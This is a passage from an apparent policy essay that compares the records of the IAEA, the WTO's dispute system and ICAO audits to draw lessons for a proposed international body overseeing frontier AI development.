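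Nobody had threatened to bomb South Africa's nuclear sites. Cuban troops were leaving neighboring Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, so the weapons had lost much of their purpose. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, and may not have wanted to hand the bombs to the Black majority government that was likely to follow. International sanctions over apartheid had made that isolation expensive, so outside pressure probably helped, mostly by changing what the government wanted. That made the inspectors' job much easier.

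### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted inspectors throughout the 1980s, while its scientists secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear center that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors mostly checked the material Iraq had declared, which was where it should have been.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the attack did not stop Iraq's nuclear program. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argues that it pushed Iraq's leaders into a determined secret weapons effort that had not existed before.

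Inspectors found the program only after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. The ceasefire terms let them search anywhere, and sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq gave up its banned weapons. Iraq still resisted. Soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors chasing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment, and later trapped a team in a parking lot for four days after it found documents about the weapons program. But over the following years, the inspectors dismantled what was left.

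The inspectors left in December 1998, before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing inspections, and Iraq kept the search teams out for almost four years. They returned in November 2002, as American troops gathered nearby. The following March, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, but the United States and its allies invaded that month anyway. This set a discouraging precedent for governments deciding whether to admit inspectors, because a threat gives a country little reason to comply if it may be attacked either way.

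Iraq's hidden program led the IAEA to write the Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997. States that adopt it must also report on activities such as uranium mining, some nuclear research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

The protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had the protocol in force in 2024. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. An AI body that visited only the data centers on a government's list would face the same limit, and would need power records, chip sales or satellite images to look for unlisted ones.

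### North Korea's deals

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't accept safeguards until 1992, after the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, about 90 grams, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions.

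In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and the two governments reached a deal that October. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant under IAEA supervision, and the United States promised it two power reactors and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year.

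The freeze held for eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Inspectors came back in 2007 under another deal that traded aid for a freeze. North Korea expelled them again in 2009, and they have not returned despite years of UN sanctions.

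### Iran, from the 2015 deal to the 2026 war

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's undeclared nuclear sites in 2002. In December 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq and while European governments were offering talks, Iran began to apply the Additional Protocol. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). That same month, the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Several rounds of UN sanctions followed, but Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013.

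In the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran agreed to enrich uranium no further than 3.67 percent, stockpile no more than 300 kg of it and apply the Additional Protocol again in return for relief from sanctions. Other governments lifted many of their sanctions in January 2016. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues write that Iran stayed within the limits at first, as IAEA inspectors confirmed, but gradually abandoned them as American sanctions tightened. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, and inspectors have not seen its centrifuge workshops since. By September 2024 it had also barred enrichment experts from the inspection team, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi*.

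On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Iran told the IAEA that day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors visit it. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, so the inspectors canceled the visit. The United States bombed three of the facilities on June 22. By the end of June the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

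In practice, Iran still let inspectors into some places. They returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for further visits. Later that month the old UN sanctions came back into force. In November the Board passed a resolution demanding more information. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day but kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites. By February 27, 2026, they had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities. The remaining one was a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. Iran had not let them into any of the facilities that had been attacked.

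The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, and the IAEA stopped all inspections there. Inspectors have since visited only Bushehr, most recently in September. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only facility they have inspected since June 2025, but they also visited other facilities between the two wars.

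In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed an interim deal. Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that Grossi said the deal gave inspectors access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in. By Iran's account, the United States broke the deal three weeks later by resuming its attacks. On September 9, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges that the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which both voted against the referral, can veto sanctions.

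The most worrying material is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Weapons typically use about 90 percent, and most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is already done. The stock contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The 440.9 kg is an estimate for June 13, 2025. The IAEA has not been able to verify the material since then and doesn't know how much survived the bombing or where it is.

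### Who stopped the inspections?

Iran blames the attacks for the lack of inspections. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible." Najafi argued that treaty law lets a state suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. Najafi added that the IAEA had stopped inspections first and had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks about resuming inspections could not proceed while the US president was publicly threatening further attacks.

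Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling." The four governments cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from visiting the damaged sites. Farrey (2026), speaking for the same governments in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, also pointed to Iran's long record of obstruction. Farrey said the Board had waited more than a year after its finding before reporting Iran, to give Iran more chances to cooperate.

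Grossi's position is closer to the Western one. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created "an unprecedented situation," but it told Iran that cooperation could not depend on removing what Iran saw as threats.

Each account explains part of the record. Iran was already restricting inspectors well before the bombing, so the attacks can't be the whole cause. But on the eve of the first attack it had agreed to open its new plant, and between the wars it admitted inspectors to nearly every undamaged site, so it wasn't refusing all inspections. Its claim that access is impossible looks weak at Isfahan, where satellite images taken before the second war showed vehicles regularly at the entrance to tunnels that had held enriched uranium. Iran could also have sent the IAEA a written report on the uranium without letting anyone into a damaged building. It may be hiding the material to keep the option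 of building a bomb, or because it expects the United States and Israel to attack whatever it declares. Outsiders can't tell which from its refusal, and both could be true.

### What inspectors know

An accurate declaration is also useful to an attacker. The IAEA has a duty to protect the industrial secrets and other confidential information it learns, but states have to trust the agency to do so. In a 2026 letter to the IAEA, Iran stressed that duty and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program.

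The fear of spying has some basis. In 1999, American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programs, to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a new body later that year. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections separately, but any inspection body that relies on governments for intelligence and staff could face the same suspicion.

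This weakens the argument that the threat of sabotage would make states welcome inspectors into their AI data centers. The inspectors would learn where a center is, how it gets its power and perhaps how its security works. A government that expected an attack might instead hide the site, as Iran may be doing with its uranium. Inspectors could reduce the danger by reporting only whether a site passed or failed, but they would still have to know its location.

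### What threats have achieved

Threats seem to have brought inspectors in. Iraq readmitted them in 2002 as an invading army assembled nearby, and fear of attack or further sanctions probably influenced North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2003. But other governments also offered North Korea oil and a promise of reactors, and Iran got talks in 2003 and sanctions relief in 2016. Nobody can say whether the threats or the offers would have worked alone. Both countries cut back access after losing benefits they had bargained for, which suggests that the benefits mattered. Iraq in 2002 comes closest to a case of fear alone, and its cooperation lasted only a few months before the invasion.

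Bombing has a worse record than threats. Inspectors lost access in Iraq after the 1998 bombing, and in Iran after the bombings of 2025 and 2026. In each case they left for their own safety, and the government then had a reason, or an excuse, not to let them return. The obvious exception is Iraq in 1991, but a coalition had defeated its army and could dictate the ceasefire terms, and no oversight body could do that to the United States or China.

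Murphy reports that the strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged all three of the enrichment plants known to be operating, and supporters could reasonably say that this was the aim. But the strikes also caused inspectors to lose track of enough uranium for about ten bombs. The outcome could be worse with AI, because an attack might destroy a data center but leave copies of its models elsewhere, with nobody left to look for them.

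The famous cases may also make threats look weaker than they are, because a country that gives up its plans early attracts little attention. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of American sanctions kept countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programs. Most of the countries that were sanctioned had already decided they could bear it. A country that relies on American chips might likewise give in to a quiet warning long before its developers broke an AI limit. That would be coercion, but by the United States rather than an international body.

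### Would leading AI states claim an exemption?

The NPT exempted the countries that already had the bomb because nobody could make them give it up. The United States and China are in a similar position with frontier AI, so they would probably seek some exemption too. Belfield doesn't propose one, but would deny chips to uncertified countries and have the United States and its allies run a frontier AI project. Countries outside that group might see this as a repeat of the nuclear division, with a few states building the most powerful technology and the rest accepting inspections.

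More than 180 states accepted that division in the NPT, but India called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out and built its own bomb. Exempting some countries would also weaken an AI body more than it weakens the IAEA. Safeguards are meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to new countries, and inspectors can help do that without entering an American weapons laboratory. If the danger comes from the most capable AI models, a body that can't inspect the countries where developers train them would miss most of what it was set up to check.

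A full exemption would be hard to defend in public, so the leaders might ask for a narrower one, like the national security exclusion in the American offer to the IAEA. Because the same AI model can serve civilian and military customers, a government could declare its leading developer's best model a defense project and keep inspectors out.

Nuclear powers have sometimes accepted much closer inspection from each other than from the IAEA. Under START I, a treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, each side could keep inspectors at some of the other's facilities around the clock and search any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. The United States and China might likewise prefer to inspect each other's data centers and leave everyone else's to the international body.

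## Do powerful members obey rulings they lose? The WTO's record

The WTO's record is better evidence than the IAEA's of whether a great power would obey an order it disliked, because IAEA inspectors have little authority over the nuclear powers. Kucik, Peritz and Puig (2022), in *Legalization and Compliance*, count 58 rulings against the United States between 1995 and 2015, and 28 against the European Union. Both governments obeyed some of these rulings on time and others late or only in part. The United States later stopped the WTO's appeals court from working.

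### How a dispute works

Only governments can bring WTO cases. A company that wants to challenge a foreign trade barrier has to persuade its own government to bring the case, and the company often supplies much of the evidence. In the 1990s Kodak complained that Japan was keeping Kodak film out of Japanese shops, and the United States took the case to the WTO and lost in 1998. An AI developer that objected to an international body's order might likewise need its host state to appeal.

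The complaining government first asks the other for consultations. If these don't settle the matter within 60 days, it can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all the members, to set up a panel, usually of three trade experts. The accused government can block the first request by objecting, but it can't block the second. The United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on extra US duties of 25 and 12.5 percent on November 24, 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

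The panel decides whether the policy breaks WTO rules. Its report becomes binding unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Until December 2019, appeals went to the Appellate Body, where three of the seven judges heard each case and could uphold, change or reverse the panel's legal conclusions.

A government that loses then has a deadline to change its policy, on average about 11 months after the Appellate Body's report. If it misses the deadline, it can offer compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides can't agree on compensation, the winner can get permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. If they disagree about the amount of retaliation, arbitrators limit it to roughly the value of the trade the winner loses because of the illegal policy. The loser owes nothing for the harm it did before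 the deadline.

A government that values its policy more than the trade it would lose to retaliation on this scale can keep the policy and accept the tariffs. It can also gain a year or two just by defending the case. An AI body that copied this timetable couldn't enforce a six-month delay, because the six months would be over before the deadline to comply.

### How often losers comply

Kucik and colleagues studied 415 disputes. Of these, 175 ended in a ruling, and the defendant lost 158. The researchers counted a government as complying only if it changed its policy, usually by removing or altering a trade barrier. By that test, governments complied on time in just under half of the 158 cases. The study's text gives 75 cases (48 percent), but one of its tables gives 72 (46 percent).

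Governments that complied changed their policy an average of about 485 days, or 16 months, after the ruling. This average doesn't measure how late they were, and it excludes governments that never complied. The table gives the figures for some of the most frequent defendants.

| Defendant | Rulings lost | Complied on time | Share on time | Average days to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58 | 26 | 45% | 527 |
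| European Union | 28 | 7 | 25% | 379 |
| China | 10 | 7 | 70% | 314 |
| South Korea | 7 | 6 | 86% | 239 |
| Japan | 6 | 1 | 17% | 1,171 |
| All members | 158 | 72 | 46% | 484 |

The EU met only a quarter of its deadlines, but when it complied, it was faster on average than the United States. South Korea's rate looks impressive but is based on seven cases.

Researchers who also count late compliance get higher rates. Kucik and colleagues found that the government eventually changed its policy in about 70 percent of the cases they studied. The trade lawyer William Davey judged that 83 percent of 58 disputes from the WTO's first ten years had ended in successful implementation, but Kucik and colleagues object that he didn't verify whether the new policies complied. Late compliance still helps in trade because exporters regain a market, but it would help much less if an AI model were already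 in circulation.

These rates describe hard disputes, so everyday compliance with trade rules is probably better. Governments adopted more than 12,000 protectionist policies between 2009 and 2020 but filed only 220 WTO disputes. They also settled or dropped many disputes before a ruling.

The evidence is mixed on whether fear of retaliation makes governments comply. Defendants that sell a larger share of their exports to the winner have more to fear, but Kucik and colleagues found no clear link between that share and compliance on time. Among governments that eventually complied, those with a larger share took longer. However, defendants with much larger economies than their opponents were less likely to comply on time, as one would expect if fear mattered. The United States had a better compliance record than its size would predict.

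### When judges extended earlier rulings

Under WTO rules, a ruling binds only the governments in that dispute, but the Appellate Body relied heavily on its earlier decisions. Kucik and colleagues classified more than 5,500 uses of precedent in its reports. In about 77 percent of these uses, the judges followed an earlier ruling on a similar question. In about 10 percent, they extended a ruling, applying it to an area of law that the earlier case hadn't covered. Two-thirds of the reports that used precedent contained at least one extension.

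The best-known fight was over zeroing, a method that the US Commerce Department used to calculate duties on dumped goods, meaning exports sold below their home price. Suppose a foreign steelmaker charges $100 a ton at home and sells one ton to an American buyer for $90 and another for $110. On average it isn't dumping. With zeroing, the department would count the second sale as zero dumping instead of letting it offset the first, so it would find $10 of dumping on $200 of sales and could charge a 5 percent duty.

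Mexico challenged the method, and in 2008 the Appellate Body extended its earlier rulings to decide in Mexico's favor. The American Iron and Steel Institute, which represents steelmakers, urged the Commerce Department not to change its method, arguing that new obligations should come only from negotiations. The United States missed its April 2009 deadline to comply and didn't reach even a partial settlement until April 2013.

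Kucik and colleagues found the same pattern across the 158 cases. With no extensions, their model predicts that a defendant has a 51 percent chance of complying on time (95 percent confidence interval 41 to 62 percent). With about seven, the chance falls to 23 percent (3 to 43 percent). These estimates are imprecise, and a second model gives a smaller drop, from 49 to 29 percent. Among governments that did comply, those facing many extensions took more than a year longer to do so.

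This is a correlation, and judges may extend precedent most in cases that would be hard to obey anyway. Kucik and colleagues tried to rule this out by accounting for the subject of the dispute, the size of the economies, the number of companies involved and the possibility that governments appeal the most contentious cases. The result held, but nobody can measure everything that makes a ruling hard to accept.

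Even if extensions do cause delay, the data can't show why. Governments may resist because they think the judges had no right to extend the rules, which would support the view that legitimacy affects compliance, or because a broader ruling makes them give up more. These explanations are hard to separate, since an extension usually gives governments both reasons to resist.

### Steel, cotton and beef

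In March 2002, President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on many kinds of imported steel and planned to keep them for three years. The EU and seven other members complained, and the Appellate Body ruled against the United States in November 2003. The EU was ready to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed to win the next year. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month.

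This is the WTO's clearest example of a threat changing a great power's policy. Still, the tariffs had already protected steelmakers for 21 months, and American manufacturers that bought steel wanted them lifted. The EU's threat probably sped up a decision that was becoming easier to make.

Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies at the WTO in 2002 and won on appeal in 2005. Congress repealed one program, but WTO judges found that this wasn't enough. In 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate, and Brazil prepared to raise tariffs and suspend some American patents and copyrights. The United States then agreed to pay $147.3 million a year to a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers while it kept most of its subsidies. It settled the dispute in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million.

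The EU held out longest, over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU missed its May 1999 deadline to comply, and the United States put 100 percent tariffs on $116.8 million of European exports a year, including Roquefort cheese. The tariffs were never likely to change the policy, because European consumers strongly opposed hormone-treated beef. In 2009 the EU agreed to import more hormone-free beef, and the United States later dropped the tariffs, but the ban is still in force.

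Retaliation also depends on who won. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling. Arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but it never did, and the United States kept the restrictions.

Some evidence suggests that powerful members obey rulings even when they have little reason to fear retaliation. In 1996 the United States lost the first case the Appellate Body decided, a complaint by Venezuela and Brazil about rules for cleaner gasoline. Neither country could do much damage to the American economy, yet the United States changed the rules by its deadline. It may have felt bound to obey, but self-interest explains the decision about as well, since the United States had just helped to create the court and expected to win cases there.

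When the United States doesn't comply, it rarely claims a right to ignore the ruling. In 2000 it lost a case over a copyright law that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying for it. Twenty-five years later, it was still filing regular progress reports. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative promised to "continue to confer" with the EU and Congress. Hurd would count such excuses as possible evidence that a government respects a rule, but after this long they look more like a formality.

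### How the appeals court stopped working

The Dispute Settlement Body appoints Appellate Body judges by consensus, so any member can veto an appointment. Judges served four years and could serve a second term if no member objected. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it disagreed with decisions he had helped write. In response, former judges including Abi-Saab, Bacchus and Baptista wrote to the members and recommended a single, longer term to protect the judges' independence.

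The first Trump administration went further and began blocking every appointment in 2017, as Zhou and Gao describe in *‘Overreaching’ or ‘Overreacting’?*. As judges' terms ended, nobody replaced them. By December 11, 2019, only one judge remained, and an appeal needed three. The Biden administration continued the block.

Panels can still hear cases, but a losing government can now file an appeal that nobody will decide. The winner can't retaliate until the appeals are over, so the ruling has no legal force. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, found that panels issued 25 reports from 2020 through 2022, and governments filed such appeals against 18 of them. The defendant filed 17 of those appeals. A complainant that loses has little reason to appeal, since no court can reverse the panel.

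The United States filed eight of the 18 appeals and India three. The EU and China, which both wanted the court back, filed one each. New complaints fell to about seven a year, from an average of 24 over the previous 25 years. Pahis thinks the risk of an appeal into the void is almost certainly one reason for the drop.

In April 2020 the EU, China and 17 other members announced a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members promise to take appeals against each other to three arbitrators, drawn from a pool of ten, and to treat the outcome as binding. The first such appeal concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and the arbitrators decided it in less than 90 days.

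By September 2026 the arrangement had 62 members that accounted for 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Members include Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Mexico, but not the United States.

Agreeing in advance to arbitrate seems to make a difference. One side usually appealed into the void when neither the MPIA nor another agreement required arbitration. When the two sides had agreed to arbitrate, losing defendants appealed in only two of five disputes. The numbers are small, and governments that agree to arbitration may be more willing to comply anyway.

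Pahis points out that a government doesn't know whether it will be the complainant or the defendant in its next case, so it has an interest in a fair court. Once a dispute begins, the defendant would often prefer no court. Turkey had not joined the MPIA, but it agreed to arbitrate with the EU while each had a case pending against the other. If both had appealed to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body, neither could have enforced a win.

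### The deadlock in 2026

On February 24, 2026, the United States blocked a request from 130 members to start filling the Appellate Body's seven vacancies, its 95th such refusal. At the same meeting, it appealed to that body in a case brought by China, after a ruling that some US clean energy tax credits broke WTO rules (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The EU had also appealed to the empty Appellate Body in November 2025, in a dispute over its duties on Indonesian steel, after repeatedly asking Indonesia to agree to arbitration under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA).

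Trade ministers who met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, that March left without an overall declaration or agreement on their main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The chair's summary, which Third World Network quoted, postponed work on dispute settlement until after the conference, "when conditions are ripe." Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension of the WTO's ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, so the United States was not the only country using a veto. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that the WTO would "play only a limited role" in future trade policy.

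In June the United States refused, for the 98th time, a request to fill the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. It argued that repeating the proposal did nothing for reform, and Colombia, speaking for the 130 members behind the request, replied that reform talks were no reason to leave the body empty (Kanth 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). By November 24, 132 members supported the request and the United States had refused it 102 times.

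The reform talks have achieved little. In June 2022 members set a 2024 deadline for restoring a working system, and they missed it. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found that positions had reportedly come closer in only one area, help for developing countries that want to bring cases, with no reported movement even there since December 2024. In October 2026 members discussed making panel reports final, which would abolish all appeals, including appeals into the void.

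The United States has not left the WTO, and it was paying its membership contributions when ministers met in Yaoundé, according to IDOS's *After Yaoundé*. It can still take part in negotiations and bring complaints, and it can block any panel ruling against it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which is unable to hear appeals.

### Did the judges go too far?

The United States objects that the Appellate Body made law. WTO rulings may not "add to or diminish" the rights and obligations that members agreed to. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) accuses the judges of departing from the agreed text and then treating their own interpretations as precedent. The United States could then be bound by rules that Congress never approved. In October 2026 it gave other members a list of 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

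Other complaints were procedural. Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, list several, such as the Appellate Body missing its 90-day deadline for decisions and letting judges finish cases after their terms had ended. The United States also objected when judges reviewed a panel's findings of fact or gave opinions on questions they didn't need to answer.

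Defenders reply that somebody had to decide what vague rules meant. Only the members can adopt official interpretations, but they have rarely, if ever, done so, as Regulating for Globalization's *The AB's Seven Deadly Sins* (2019) points out. The Appellate Body still had to decide the cases that governments brought, and clarifying a rule is hard to distinguish from making one. Treating similar cases alike also helps make a court legitimate. If judges banned zeroing for one country and allowed it for another, the loser would have good reason to complain.

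The compliance data give each side some support. Governments complied less with rulings that extended earlier ones, but whether a ruling followed earlier ones had no statistically significant effect. Governments therefore seem to tolerate a consistent court but resist one that keeps widening its rules. The US complaint is strongest where negotiators left a rule vague because they couldn't agree. Judges who then choose one side's reading give that side something it failed to win in the negotiations.

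That doesn't justify leaving the court empty for seven years. The MPIA already addresses several of the procedural complaints, because its arbitrators aim to decide within 90 days and may address only the legal questions they need to settle a dispute. The United States hasn't joined. It may sincerely object to overreach, but it also benefits from the empty court, because it has repeatedly escaped rulings against it by appealing them to a court that can't hear the appeals.

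### Who appoints the judges of an AI body?

If appointments to an AI oversight body required consensus, the United States could disable the body without disobeying any order, by rejecting candidates until too few officials remained to make decisions. This would stop every case, including those against other countries' developers, whereas defying an order to delay a model would affect only one case and might embarrass the government in court at home. The government could also describe blocking appointments as a demand for reform.

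WTO panels have survived because either side in a dispute can ask the WTO's director-general to choose the panelists if the two sides can't agree. An AI treaty could use the same rule for the people who decide appeals, let them stay in office until somebody replaces them, or have members appoint them by majority vote. Some trade lawyers have argued that WTO members could already fill the Appellate Body by majority vote, but the members have never tried, perhaps because they fear that the United States would ignore the new judges or leave the WTO.

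An order to hold back a model would also have to stay in force during an appeal. Otherwise a developer could release the model while its government appealed, and the court would never rule if it had no judges. To protect developers from mistaken orders, the treaty could require a quick decision and let the order lapse after a fixed time. But a government could then gain again from keeping the court empty, so an independent official would need the power to extend the order.

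All these safeguards would make the body harder for its strongest member to control, and therefore less attractive to join. MIRI's draft treaty instead lets its council act only by consensus, which may be necessary to get the United States and China to join. The WTO's record gives some reason not to make that concession. The United States has vetoed judges more than a hundred times but has stayed in the organization, so it apparently considers leaving worse than blocking appointments. If an AI treaty removed the veto, a government that wanted to stop the body would have to withdraw openly and lose any benefits of membership.

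Rules for AI will also be vague in places. Officials will have to decide what counts as an adequate safety case, and each decision will affect later ones. If members can't easily correct an interpretation they dislike, they may attack the officials who made it, as the United States did. A treaty could let a large majority of members overturn an interpretation for future cases while leaving the order in the current case in force. A government that lost the vote might still try to block the body, but it would find it harder to argue that it had no other remedy.

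If the United States left an AI oversight body, the remaining members could set up a substitute like the MPIA, but it would do less good. The MPIA is useful without American membership because countries outside the United States still trade a great deal with one another. An AI substitute would have few developers to oversee, since few frontier developers are based outside the United States and China.

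## Can market access replace punishment? ICAO's record

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes aviation safety standards but depends on countries to press one another to meet them. A country's aviation regulator can refuse to let an airline it considers unsafe land there. This is a more direct response than the tariffs the United States put on Roquefort cheese when the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. Such pressure has led several governments to rebuild weak regulators, but it has had much less effect on Russia.

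### From a standard to an airline

ICAO's 193 member states elect a 40-seat Council, which adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless most member states register disapproval. No single government can block a standard the way the United States has blocked the appointment of judges at the WTO.

A state can still decline to follow the standard. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's 1944 founding treaty, a government that finds a standard impracticable has to tell ICAO how its rules differ. For example, ICAO sets an upper age limit of 65 for pilots on international airline flights. Canada has no such limit, but a 66-year-old Canadian pilot can't fly an airliner to New York, because the United States applies the limit in its own airspace.

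Otherwise, the state writes the standard into national law and its regulator enforces it on airlines. The regulator certifies that each aircraft is fit to fly, licenses the pilots and approves the airline's operations. Article 33 requires other countries to recognize the aircraft certificates and pilot licenses if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. French officials therefore normally accept a Kenyan aircraft's certificate instead of certifying the aircraft again themselves. They are deferring to Kenya's regulator, but they can stop if they conclude that it isn't doing its job. The certification plan that Trager and colleagues proposed for AI would work in much the same way.

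Governments also need to know where other countries' rules differ. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, only a little over 60 percent of audited states have an effective system for identifying and reporting these differences.

### Why ICAO rarely punishes anyone

The Chicago Convention does contain penalties. If an airline ignores a final ruling in a dispute between states, the other members must close their airspace to it. ICAO's Assembly, where every member has a vote, must also suspend the voting rights of a state that defaults. But both penalties depend on the treaty's procedure for settling disputes, and the Council did not rule on the merits of a dispute until 2025.

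The Council's members are governments that need each other's cooperation to keep flights running, so they have usually preferred to negotiate. Punishment would also do little about the most common problem, a shortage of staff. ICAO's auditors found that 45 percent of states don't ensure that their aviation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified staff. Airlines often pay inspectors more than the government does. A fine would take money from a regulator that already has too little, so ICAO offers training and technical help instead, much as Chayes and Chayes would recommend.

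### What auditors find

ICAO began auditing governments' safety oversight in 1999. Its auditors work through a long list of questions, such as whether the regulator has a plan for inspecting airlines. The score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer:

Score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country scores 70 percent if auditors are satisfied with its answers to 490 of the 700 questions that apply to it. ICAO had audited 187 states by the end of 2024, and it counts 86 that score at least 75 percent. The global average rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024. In July 2026, ICAO announced that the average had reached 69 percent in 2025.

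The average doesn't show that states score much higher for writing rules than for enforcing them. The table compares their scores at the end of 2024 for having an adequate aviation law and for fixing the safety problems that inspectors find.

| Region | Aviation law | Fixing safety problems |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 85% | 70% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69% | 57% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 74% | 38% |
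| Western and Central Africa | 83% | 36% |
| World | 78% | 57% |

Western and Central Africa scores almost as well as Europe on its laws but only about half as well on fixing problems. A government can copy a good law from another country, but it needs trained inspectors to find faults and political support to shut down a well-connected airline. An AI oversight body that certified countries mainly on their laws would probably miss the same weakness.

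Scores also vary by subject. States average 82.5 percent on keeping aircraft fit to fly but only 56.1 percent on investigating accidents. The airlines' trade association, IATA, found that investigators completed only 63 percent of accident reports on time between 2019 and 2023, and 19 percent in Africa, according to UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*. One likely reason is that foreign regulators can turn away an aircraft with a doubtful certificate but seldom ban a country's airlines over a late accident report. ICAO also points out that it started auditing accident investigation six years after airworthiness. Reports of AI incidents could be neglected too if access to foreign markets depended only on a model's test results.

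Many of the scores are old. The *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* (Jackson, 2021) found that ICAO had last checked 11 percent of states more than ten years earlier, and another 23 percent between five and ten years earlier. States had 36,407 unfinished plans for fixing problems, and ICAO had not yet assessed 6,250 of them. Some governments were frustrated that ICAO hadn't had time to confirm their improvements and raise their scores. The backlog may still be growing. In 2025 auditors identified 2,862 problems and closed 985, while states postponed seven audits or other checks, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). An AI body with the same staffing problem would certify countries based on models that developers had long since replaced.

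### Do audits make flying safer?

ICAO offers two kinds of evidence that they do. Of 89 cases in which it could compare a state's latest audit with an earlier one, the score rose in 50, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. Fatal accidents have also declined since the audits began, even though traffic has grown. The number is well below what ICAO projects by applying the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to later traffic. In 2025 there were four fatal accidents on 38 million scheduled flights of larger aircraft.

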